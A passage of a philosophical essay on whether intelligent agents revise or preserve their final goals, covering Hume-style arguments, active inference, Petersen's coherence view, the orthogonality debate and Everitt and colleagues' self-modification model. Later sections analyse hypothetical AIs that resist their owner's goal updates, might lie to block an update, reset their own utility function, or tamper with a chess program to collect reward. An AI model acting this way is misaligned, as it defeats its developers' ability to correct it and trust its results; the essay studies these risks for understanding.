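Bradley and List instead separate plain facts, such as when the crop ripens, from facts about value, such as whether early ripening is good. If an agent's beliefs about the two are completely independent, its desires can follow its beliefs about value without breaking Invariance, as long as it learns only plain facts. Lewis's message causes trouble because it mixes the two kinds of fact. But in this version, plain facts never affect the agent's beliefs about basic values, so learning botany would not help the controller judge whether a greenhouse full of healthy plants was worth having.

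Bradley and List think we should give up Invariance when facts and values are correlated. Their example is a decathlete who is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump, and so hopes that athletic merit depends mostly on jumping. If the athlete learns that they will do well in the 100 metres, that preference might reverse. Bradley and Stefánsson show that Invariance contradicts the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using. This doesn't rescue the simple link, however, because they also have a counterexample to any version in which things are either good or not good, with nothing in between.

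In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed what may be a better formula, that a rational person wants things to the extent of their expected goodness. If the controller gives an early crop a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth 2, it should want one to degree 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Broome argued that this formula is consistent with decision theory and that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, provided that the content of a statement about value isn't fixed.

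Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had already found a loophole of this kind. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever the agent's state of mind. If the sentence instead means something like "I approve of A", its content can shift with the agent's attitudes, and Lewis's proof no longer works. Lewis had anticipated this objection and thought it too easy a victory. Hájek and Pettit replied that an easy victory still counts, and that "good" or "right" has this kind of meaning in several respectable theories of ethics.

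A link between an agent's desires and its beliefs about what is good does little to make final goals correctable. A controller that takes "good" to mean "what I approve of" could learn that it had misjudged its own attitudes, but it wouldn't thereby learn that the attitudes were mistaken. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that the link is only a claim about rational agents, and that "good" in it can mean whatever satisfies the agent's considered desires. A machine devoted to paperclips could satisfy that version perfectly. The link would let evidence correct final goals only if the agent had beliefs about some value that didn't depend on what it already wanted, evidence that bore on those beliefs, and desires that followed them. The mathematics doesn't imply that an AI would have all three.

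### Reward as a standard from outside

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through reward, can change what the system pursues without giving it any reason to change. Suppose that every season the controller either forces its plants or grows them gently, with a 50% chance of each. After a rewarded season, training moves the probability of the method it used a tenth of the way towards 100%. If only forcing earns a reward, then after ten rewarded seasons the probability of forcing is

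1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

If the owner had rewarded gentle growing instead, the same arithmetic would have raised its probability to 83%. The difference comes entirely from what the owner chose to reward, and the controller doesn't have to know about that choice, let alone agree with it.

The standard that shapes an agent's desires can be built into its body without being one of those desires. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay that compares learning algorithms with agents that have desires, suggests that human intelligence develops through learning within a lifetime, while evolution supplied the reward functions. If that's right, everyone has a standard that shaped their desires but that they may not endorse. For example, someone whose brain rewards sugar can still want to eat less of it.

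Petersen reports Bostrom's view that a reward signal can't teach an AI a complex final goal because the signal is, in effect, the final goal. A machine rewarded when its cameras show a big pile of paperclips might learn to stare at photographs of paperclips. Petersen suggests that several signals through different senses would be harder to fool, much as evolution got animals to reproduce by rewarding eating, mating and so on. Levine, however, says that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't adopt it as their own objective, particularly in situations unlike their training environment. He adds that a theory that could predict an agent's objective from its training would be an important advance.

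Hume's dilemma applies either way. If the system wanted reward from the start, training has only taught it better ways to get it. If training replaced one final goal with another, the new goal may be better or worse by the developers' standard, but the old goal gave the system no reason to adopt it. Training by reward is therefore a poor model of an agent working out for itself what to want. It also follows that feedback will improve a system's goals only as far as the people or processes behind the reward have a good standard and express it accurately.

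### Goals written as probabilities

Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, represents both beliefs and goals as probability distributions, even though their different directions of fit suggest that they need different mathematics. Since Bayes' rule changes probabilities in response to evidence, why doesn't it change the goal too?

In Levine's account, an agent has a belief about the hidden state of the world, and also a goal distribution, g, over the observations it would like to receive. An observation x is surprising, measured against the goal, to the extent of −log g(x). A creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising in this sense, and puts on a coat. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest score, where

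score = expected surprise measured against g − information the agent expects to gain

Suppose the controller's goal distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to a warm greenhouse and 0.1 to a cold one. With natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.11 for warmth and 2.30 for cold. If heating gives an 80% chance of warmth and not heating gives 30%, the expected surprise is about 0.54 for heating and 1.64 for not heating. If we ignore the information term, the controller turns on the heater.

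If the heater breaks and a hundred mornings in a row are cold, the controller comes to expect cold, but g still puts 0.9 on warmth. Evidence doesn't change g because whoever wrote the equations left it out of the belief update and used it only to score plans. Its form as a probability distribution makes no difference. A utility function is protected in the same way, and Levine shows that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as the logarithm of a goal distribution plus a constant.

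Without this protection, the controller would treat g as an ordinary forecast and update it with experience. If g started with the weight of ten mornings, nine warm and one cold, then after a hundred more mornings, all cold, the probability of warmth under g would be only 9/110, or about 0.08. Cold would then be the less surprising outcome, so the controller would leave the heater off even if someone repaired it. Critics of active inference raised a similar worry, that an agent trying to avoid surprise would look for a dark, quiet room where nothing happens. Levine says that the standard answers are the goal distribution and the value the agent puts on information. The first answer works only if the agent doesn't adjust its goal distribution to match what it sees.

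The information term makes the agent seek information about the state of the world for its own sake, but it doesn't give the agent a way to question its goal. Petersen notes that the free energy approach, from which active inference comes, takes the goal as given in one way or another, as does AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.

In a real system, it may be unclear whether evidence has changed the goal. If the controller stops using the heater, it might now have a belief that the heater is broken, or warmth might no longer be its goal. Levine notes that we can't answer such questions from behaviour without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal.

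Someone could design an agent that treats its goal as uncertain. Levine explains that an agent unsure how the world works can treat the unknown quantities as part of the hidden state and learn them from its observations. Formally, the same method works for an unknown goal, but the agent would need a rule for how likely each observation is if a given goal is the right one. A run of cold mornings is evidence about the heater on almost any sensible rule, but whether it is also evidence that the greenhouse ought to be cold depends on a rule the controller must have before it takes its first reading.

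## Must an intelligent agent revise its final goals?

People change their minds about what is worth having, and they usually think experience helped. Some philosophers conclude that an intelligent agent should be as willing to revise its goals as its beliefs, and a few argue that a sufficiently intelligent one would have to be. But an agent that can revise its final goals might not benefit from doing so, and even if it would benefit, it might not have to revise them.

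### Trying out an end

In *Theory of Valuation* and other works, the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) wanted philosophers to stop looking for an ultimate end and look for a way to improve our judgments about what to value. His method was to act on those judgments and see how things turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes his idea of a value judgment as roughly the hypothesis "try it, you'll like it".

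The encyclopedia's example is a woman who eats ice cream out of habit and doesn't know that she is lactose-intolerant. She values ice cream but has never asked whether she should. Then she notices that it gives her a stomach ache, and she imagines how it would go if she gave up ice cream, took pills or switched to a lactose-free kind. If she decides that the pills would be a nuisance and the lactose-free ice cream tastes just as good, she has a new end, and unlike with her old habit, she understands why she is pursuing it. She can reconsider if the new ice cream disappoints her.

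Dewey thought that ends come from experience in the first place. A newborn baby cries when it is hungry, but not in order to get anything. It starts to cry for milk only after it finds that crying brings milk. What the child later wants depends a great deal on how its parents respond. This is very close to the claim that an agent has to learn what it wants by acting and seeing what happens.

Eames (1961) notes in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* that Dewey regarded all this as a special case of his general method of inquiry. But a scientist who tests a hypothesis only has to observe the result, whereas the woman in the example also has to dislike it. Someone who didn't mind stomach aches would get the same information and carry on eating.

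So each test relies on something the person already likes or dislikes. This doesn't defeat Dewey's method, because it can be a different thing each time, and people have hundreds of likes and dislikes to set against one another. The woman might later decide that enjoying birthday parties is worth an occasional stomach ache, using one of her likes to question the dislike she relied on before.

A greenhouse controller that values only the number of healthy plants can try a new watering schedule and find that the results are bad. It can't test its goal of plant health in the same way, because it has no other value to judge that goal by. Dewey's method therefore describes well how an agent with many values might revise any one of them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, suggests building AI this way, by blending many simple values into a complex final value that the system can learn.

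### Filling in a vague goal

Even an agent with a single goal may need to make that goal more specific if it is vague. According to specificationism, some of our reasoning about what to do consists of filling in ends that are too abstract to act on. Petersen takes this definition from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, and names papers by Aurel Kolnai (1962) and David Wiggins (1975) as the key sources. Someone who wants a beautiful garden, for example, has to decide whether that means roses, a lawn or a patch of wild flowers. A gardener who chooses roses is partly deciding what to want, rather than just choosing a means to it, such as a spade.

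Applying this to AI, Petersen argues that even "maximise paperclips", the stock example of a simple goal, is much too vague to program. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap on first use. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that doesn't help, because "like that" could refer to the clip's shape, its history or the dust on its surface. The most important question for us is whether something still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

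Nobody could answer all such questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn the rest of it. He proposes coherence as the standard. The machine's thoughts would support or conflict with one another to various degrees, and it would try to make them fit together without treating any of them as beyond question. If its goal both required and prohibited clips shorter than 20 nanometres, for example, it would have to revise or drop at least one of those requirements. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal, and he hopes to escape Hume's dilemma this way.

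Suppose the greenhouse controller has to decide whether tall, leafy plants that don't flower are healthy. The grower has marked such plants as unhealthy, and a botany textbook describes a healthy plant as one that can reproduce, but the controller has always counted green, leafy plants as healthy. If it gives the grower's marks a weight of 3, the textbook a weight of 1 and its own past practice a weight of 2, "unhealthy" wins by 4 to 2. If it raises the weight of its past practice to 5, "healthy" wins by 5 to 4.

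The demand for coherence doesn't determine these weights. Two controllers with the same evidence but different weights could end up with different ideas of health, and neither would be incoherent. Petersen himself quotes Millgram's remark that coherence is a vague concept, and that we should expect it to need specifying too. The weights do much of what a deeper goal would do, so coherence alone probably doesn't resolve the dilemma.

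Petersen hopes that coherence would lead a machine all the way to ethics. He starts from the idea that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks someone so divided hardly counts as one agent.

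Software can copy itself, so a paperclip maximiser would find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant with the same goal. Petersen argues that, looking back, it would see that it was related in the same way to its designers, and they to many other people. To work out its own goal, it would have to reconcile the goals of all these people, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

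The step backwards is the hardest to accept. The grower's purposes explain why the controller wants healthy plants, but they don't seem to give it a reason to share those purposes, any more than evolution gives people a reason to have as many children as possible. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

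He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. (Six independent steps, each 82% likely, would give roughly that figure.) He also concedes that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that a machine built to make such paperclips would have nothing left to learn about its goal.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

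Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks this concession is unnecessary, because technical terms depend on other technical terms. A metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so what an agent understands by "three centimetres" depends on what it understands by light, vacuums and seconds. If its understanding of physics changes, it may have to reinterpret its goal, or even abandon it as meaningless. Totschnig argues that a machine could keep the wording of its goal forever and still do something its designers never imagined, and that it would then, for practical purposes, have decided for itself what its goal was.

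This is possible, but he seems to exaggerate how much a goal's meaning would usually change. For example, the current definition of the metre, adopted in 1983, changed the metre's length so little that people could keep using their old rulers.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would judge whether its goal was valid. Because it would understand what goals are, it would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it. Such a controller would ask why it should care about tomatoes, and would drop the goal if it found no good answer. Totschnig expects this to happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will.

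Totschnig's opponents say people reconsider their goals because evolution left us with a muddle of motives and no real final goal, so different motives prevail at different times. Totschnig accepts that this is sometimes true, but he thinks people also change their goals because they have reached a new view of where value comes from.

He calls his argument about validity incontrovertible, but it assumes that a final goal needs a higher value behind it, which his opponents deny. If every value needed support from a higher one, the chain would never end. If the highest value doesn't need support, it's unclear why the health of tomato plants couldn't be the highest value. The controller might also fully understand that people ask for justifications of their goals and still not ask for one itself.

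Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use a similar idea to attack the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. As they reconstruct it, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise, the kind people have but more of it, and instrumental intelligence in the second, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

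Müller and Cannon illustrate a narrower and a wider kind of intelligence by comparing a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that an agent with this wider kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, since people do. But their general is only more flexible about how to win the war, and winning it is still her goal.

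Müller and Cannon have a better argument about a vastly improved Go program. To be dangerous, the program would have to think about more than the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that could think this couldn't also think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think it would be arbitrary to say that it could have the first thought but not the second.

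The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent program could consider both thoughts, but says that it might accept only one. Intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise isn't better when it doesn't affect the number of wins, and an intelligent program would see that.

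This reply works only if "better" must mean better relative to the program's own goal. People who believe in objective moral facts will disagree, and Häggström admits that their view leaves some of the issues unsettled. But even if the program knew such facts, it might not care about them. Müller and Cannon ask whether anyone could have moral insight without being motivated by it. Their argument that a general intelligence would revise a bad goal requires that nobody could, but they don't show this.

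### A deeper goal behind every change

Followers of Hume can also redescribe any apparent change of final goal as a better way of pursuing a deeper goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems was a worthier aim. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like maximising paperclips until it found a worthier goal, by some measure of worthiness, and then pursuing that one, rather than simply maximising paperclips. Bostrom treats AIs that learn their values in much the same way. Petersen quotes his view that learning changes the AI's beliefs about its goal, not the goal itself.

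This redescription fits every possible change, so we learn nothing about an agent by applying it. If a cosmic ray turned the greenhouse controller into a sales maximiser, we could say that its goal had always been to keep the plants healthy until a cosmic ray arrived and to maximise sales after that.

A more informative test is whether the supposed deeper goal affected the agent's behavior before the change. An agent that really wanted to pursue the worthiest goal would look for evidence about which goals were worthy, and would object if someone tried to delete the instruction to pursue it. If the agent does these things, Häggström's description fits, and the agent has kept its deepest goal. Scrooge does neither before the ghosts arrive, so it is more natural to say that his final goal changed.

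Hume's followers could accept this and ask by whose standard the new goal is better. Their redescription therefore doesn't show that final goals never change. It is most useful as a warning that when an agent seems to have found a reason to change its final goal, we should check whether it was relying on another goal it hadn't questioned.

### Whether any agent can avoid revising its goal

If every highly intelligent agent had to revise a bad goal, a highly intelligent agent devoted to a bad goal couldn't exist, or at least couldn't last. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show how much a person would have to believe to deny that such agents can exist.

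He starts with AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that would pursue any goal expressed as a reward but could not run on a real computer. Suppose an agent with AIXI's impossible resources wanted as many aphids as possible, and set out to design a practical AI that wanted the same. To deny that a practical AI could be highly capable and have this goal, we would have to say that even this designer would fail, and that a whole society of people would fail if they had a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to succeed.

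Another of Armstrong's arguments combines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, with an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to produce as many aphids as possible. The ordinary AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the one that leads to the most aphids. Together they form a superintelligent aphid maximiser. The oracle may know everything about ethics, but the system uses that knowledge only when it helps to produce aphids.

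If the combined system doesn't count as generally intelligent because it never questions its goal, then the claim that general intelligences revise their goals is true by definition. That definition wouldn't change what the system does, and the greenhouse would still be full of aphids. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if someone designed or used it badly.

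The goal of an AI built to maximise aphids might still change. But Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent AIs designed by people would converge on the same few goals. The designers of the aphid maximiser would try to stop its goal from changing, and for all such AIs to converge, every attempt like this would have to fail, even when the designers knew about the convergence. He adds that if designers do fail to give an AI the goal they intended, it could end up with almost any goal, and there's no obvious reason why it should be one of a particular few.

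Replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent agent with a completely rigid idea of what a paperclip is. But she isn't convinced that being unable to imagine such an agent shows that none could exist. Her doubt and Armstrong's arguments make it hard to believe that every intelligent agent must revise its final goal. An agent often does have to interpret its goal, though, especially if the people who gave it the goal left out most of the details.

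Dennis does think we are likely to build AIs whose utility functions change. An agent's model of the world can't be perfect, because a perfect model would have to be as complex as the world, so an agent that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. If every update to the controller's software had a 1% chance of altering its goal without anyone noticing, the chance that the goal survived a hundred updates would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as settling for an action that is good enough, and Dennis thinks such a system might even change its utility function on purpose.

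The mathematics of decision theory doesn't forbid such changes. Müller and Cannon quote O. B. Vassend's remark that nothing in the formal theory stops an agent from keeping its probabilities fixed and updating its utilities. For example, the controller with the moisture probe put 80% on dry soil and 20% on root rot before the probe read "wet". Instead of changing these probabilities, it could multiply the utilities in each case by the probability of a wet reading in that case, divided by the reading's overall probability of 0.26. The factor is 0.1/0.26 ≈ 0.38 for dry soil and 0.9/0.26 ≈ 3.46 for root rot.

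| Utilities | Action | Dry soil (80%) | Root rot (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Water | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Original | Withhold water | 50 | 90 | 58 |
| Revised | Water | 38 | 138 | 58 |
| Revised | Withhold water | 19 | 312 | 78 |

The revised expected utilities, 58 and 78, are the same as if the controller had updated its beliefs instead, so it still shuts the taps. But its utilities no longer count healthy plants. It now assigns 312 to a greenhouse with root rot and at most 38 to one with dry soil, so if it found a way to give the plants root rot, it would have reason to use it. The revision is possible and produces the right action this time, but anyone who wanted healthy plants would regret it.

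### Useful by whose standard?

Replacing a goal is normally a bad idea by the standard of that goal, but there are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser. The captor can read the maximiser's code and orders it to adopt the captor's goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

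Häggström notes that the example may fail for an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. He also thinks that final goals would rarely or never change except in special situations like this one. The maximiser gives up its goal because that is the best way to get more paperclips, not because it has discovered anything wrong with them.

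By the designer's standard, revision can be desirable much more often. A grower who has given the controller a bad instruction would be glad if it found a better one. But the grower can't count on it to replace only bad instructions. Totschnig accepts this. He describes his conclusion as good news, because we needn't fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and bad news, because we can't hope for a superhuman AI that stays under our control.

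Designers may be able to get much of the flexibility they want without letting the final goal change. Dennis describes an AI whose fixed goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until there are enough, then moves on to something more useful. She suggests that many people would call such a system fully autonomous even though its highest goal never changes. She also discusses AIs in which a separate set of values limits how the system may pursue its goals. If people could choose those values and state them accurately, an AI might be fully autonomous and still friendly. It is very uncertain whether people could do this, but anyone who hopes that an AI will revise its goal in a direction we would like faces the same problem.

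An agent could also judge a revision by how satisfied it would be afterwards. This is a bad test, because it favours goals that are easy to achieve. Petersen calls the danger "thinkful wishing". It reverses wishful thinking, so that we come to want the world to be how we believe it is, as when someone decides they never really wanted the grapes they couldn't reach. The controller with the faulty heater did something similar when it kept lowering its target until a cold greenhouse counted as a success.

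Survival can favour revision too. If the owner scraps every controller that fails to raise sales, most of the controllers still running after a few years will pursue sales, or at least behave as if they do. Whether this gives a controller a reason to change depends on its goals. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Bostrom suggests that software able to copy itself and swap bodies needn't care much about preserving any particular machine, and that continuity of goals might be a key part of survival for such agents. On that view, a controller that avoided being scrapped by giving up its goal of keeping its plants healthy wouldn't really have survived.

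## Would an agent that can change its goal choose to keep it?

An AI that can rewrite its own code could presumably rewrite its goal too. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering work on what such an AI would do. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them, including a tendency to preserve their goals. Bostrom thinks "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, whatever else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

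### The argument for keeping a goal

Suppose the greenhouse controller's final goal is healthy plants, and it could install an update that would make it maximise sales instead. It predicts that after the update it would force the plants, and only 40 would still be healthy in August, compared with 95 without the update. The controller judges these outcomes by the only final goal it has now, plant health, so it refuses the update. If the owner tries to install it anyway, the controller has a reason to prevent that too.

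The same reasoning works for almost any goal that concerns the future. An agent will do more for its present goal later if it still has that goal. This is why Bostrom includes goal-content integrity in his list of things that many intelligent agents would pursue regardless of their final goals. Dennis states more exactly that an agent will never choose an action that alters its utility function if it cares only about maximising that function and is intelligent enough to predict the change, even if a mechanism for altering the function exists.

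As Häggström points out, a paperclip maximiser would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. Persuading it that another goal is nobler therefore doesn't help.

In Yudkowsky's well-known example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die. He would refuse even if we assured him that he'd be perfectly content afterwards.

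The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly for the wrong reason. Gandhi thinks murder is wrong, which is a reason to refuse the pill whether or not refusing is an efficient way to get what he wants. Suppose instead that a man wants to own every Portuguese stamp from the 1920s, and the pill would make him lose interest in stamps. Taking it would leave him with fewer stamps, but it's less obvious that it would be a mistake.

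### When a goal favours its own replacement

By the same reasoning, an agent should sometimes change its goal, and Bostrom describes several situations in which this could happen. In one, other agents can see what it wants and treat it accordingly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has enough steel for 400 paperclips. A supplier offers it enough steel for another 1,000 now, in return for enough steel for 300 later. If both kept the agreement, the maximiser could make 1,100 paperclips. But once the delivery arrived, it could make 1,400 by keeping all the steel. The supplier can see the maximiser's goal and predict this, so it refuses the deal, and the maximiser can make only 400.

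The maximiser can solve the problem by giving itself a second final goal, to honour its agreements, and letting the supplier verify the change. The deal then goes ahead and there are 1,100 paperclips, so the change was a good idea by the standard of paperclips alone.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström use cases like this to build a general counterexample to goal preservation. They argue that an AI might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. In a highly competitive environment, AIs that started with different utility functions might end up with nearly the same one, because it would be the best one for bargaining.

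The argument depends on other agents being able to observe at least part of the utility function. If the supplier couldn't inspect the maximiser's code, the maximiser would do better to say it had changed its goal and then not pay. If its partners can inspect the code, though, the changes could add up. After the first deal, the maximiser judges the next one by both paperclips and honoured agreements, and after many deals with many partners, paperclips might be a small part of what it wants. An agent that could foresee the whole series would judge it by its current goal, but few agents could see that far ahead.

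Other agents may also care what the agent's goal is. In Häggström's example, a kidnapped paperclip maximiser adopts its captor's goal in exchange for a mountain of paperclips.

An agent can also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Bostrom suggests that this may be what happens when people who don't particularly like children decide to have a child. They may already value becoming someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or they may want certain experiences and a certain place in society, and the change in their goals comes with these.

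Sometimes an agent should delete part of its goal because the memory would be more useful for something else. Suppose the controller's utility function has a long section about orchids, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the greenhouse will ever contain any. If the section would save 50 plants in that case, keeping it saves 50/10,000 = 0.005 plants on average. If using the memory for something else would save 0.01 plants on average, the controller should delete the section.

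Bostrom also considers agents that follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Such an agent might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and probably choose as it does. It might then adopt the goal of helping them, since that would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. But Bostrom notes that it could get the same benefit by always acting as if it had the new goal.

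In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a counterexample that involves no other agents. An AI has two buttons, and its only goal is to push the left one as often as possible. Pushing the left button changes the AI's goal to pushing the right one as often as possible, and pushing the right button changes the goal back. The AI has no reason to protect its goal, because it can only achieve that goal by doing something that changes it.

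In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by the goal it has beforehand. So the argument implies that agents will change their goals when doing so serves their current ones. How often that happens depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. An AI with no rivals has no one to win over by changing its goal, whereas one that has to trade with others every day, or whose developers can read its goal and shut it down, might constantly find reasons to change it.

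Protecting a goal can also take too much effort or risk. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. Similarly, the controller may benefit from keeping its goal, but not enough to justify a fight with the owner.

An agent with several final goals has a further reason to hesitate before protecting one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve its goals taken together. The same applies to goal preservation. Suppose the controller also cares about being honest with the grower and can block the update only by lying. If blocking the update would save 55 plants, but the controller would accept losing 80 to avoid a lie, it will let the update go ahead.

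Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap in the argument even for a single goal. Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we need a baseline for comparison. Blocking the update could look helpful compared with installing it but useless compared with asking the owner to cancel it. Sharadin argues that the existing accounts of promotion undermine the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence. An agent that ranks all its options by expected utility doesn't need a baseline, so this objection matters most for less systematic agents.

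### Three ways to score the future

To see exactly when the argument works, it helps to have a formal model. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, let an agent choose two things at every step, an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can change its goal whenever it likes, to any goal available in the model, at no cost. They then compare three agents, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. Each one adds up the utility it expects over time, multiplying the utility of each later step by a further factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes the near future count for more. The difference is in how they score that future:

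- hedonistic: by whatever goal it will have at each step
- ignorant: by its present goal, as if its present self would go on choosing all its actions
- realistic: by its present goal, taking into account that its future self will act on its future goal

Suppose a machine has a coil of wire that it will use tomorrow. Today it only chooses whether to keep its goal of making paperclips or switch to making staples. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches, it will make 1,000 staples and no paperclips. Each paperclip or staple is worth one point to an agent that wants it, and we can ignore γ.

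| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 0 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent gives up paperclips because it will score ten times as much by its new goal. It could do even better by adopting a goal that gives everything the maximum score. Utility in the model is at most 1 per step, so a goal that always returns 1 earns a total of 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can never do better than adopt such a goal. Their example is an AI built to win at chess by typing its moves into a program. It discovers that a bug also lets it type a command that resets its utility function to 1, so it does that and no longer has any reason to win.

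It is unclear what such an agent would do next. It might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it very hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off.

The ignorant agent believes it will make 100 paperclips tomorrow whatever it does today, because it doesn't realise that a machine with a different goal will act differently. It is therefore indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it will make 50 paperclips on average. Such an agent can easily damage itself, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock because its plans leave out what the rock would do to its computer. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on will typically end up with an ignorant one.

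Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. It correctly predicts that it wouldn't make any paperclips if it became a staple maximiser, and it counts that as a loss because it judges the change by its current goal of making paperclips.

The general proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent chooses well by its original utility function and considers becoming a successor that would sometimes choose worse by that function. The agent gives some probability to every possible observation, so the successor's mistakes would lower the expected score. A successor without those mistakes is also available, so the agent won't pick the worse one. The successor it does pick will also choose well by the original function, and the same argument applies to every successor after that.

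Strictly speaking, the theorem shows that the agent will keep acting the same way, though the wording of its goal may change. A machine that will only ever have steel wire could swap "make as many paperclips as possible" for "make as many steel paperclips as possible", since it would do the same things under either goal. It could also rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard (2012) had shown only that one of the best policies for such an agent is never to modify itself. Everitt and colleagues show that all of the best policies lead only to harmless changes like these.

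But they also admit it is nearly tautological that realistic agents do well in the model, because they measure performance by an agent's original utility function, which is what a realistic agent maximises. The more useful finding is how easily the other two kinds of agent can fail to preserve their goals. To keep its goal, an agent has to understand what changing itself would do and score the result by its present goal. If it doesn't do both, it may abandon its goal even if it is a very good optimiser.

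The model also leaves out almost everything behind Bostrom's exceptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's utility never depends on what its goals are, so it can't want to become compassionate. They also assume that its observations don't depend on its goals, so a supplier can't reward it for being trustworthy, and a kidnapper can't make it an offer. Storing a goal takes no resources in the model. Since the agent picks its action and its next goal separately, it could push Gallow's left-hand button and still keep its goal. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the exceptions, and an agent in a world with other agents might change its goal even if it was perfectly realistic.

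In this model, learning doesn't count as a change of goal, or even as self-modification. An agent's policy is a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. A program that plays differently after a thousand games can still be following the same rule, because the rule already covers what to do after those games. So a realistic agent can take in any amount of feedback and still have a fixed goal.

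That isn't necessarily good for the people who built it. If they want to correct a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent will resist. It might also cheat while keeping its goal. If the chess AI were realistic, it wouldn't reset its utility function, but it might tamper with the chess program to get the reward for winning without winning.

### Marian and the blue wall

A realistic agent evaluates possible futures by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal.

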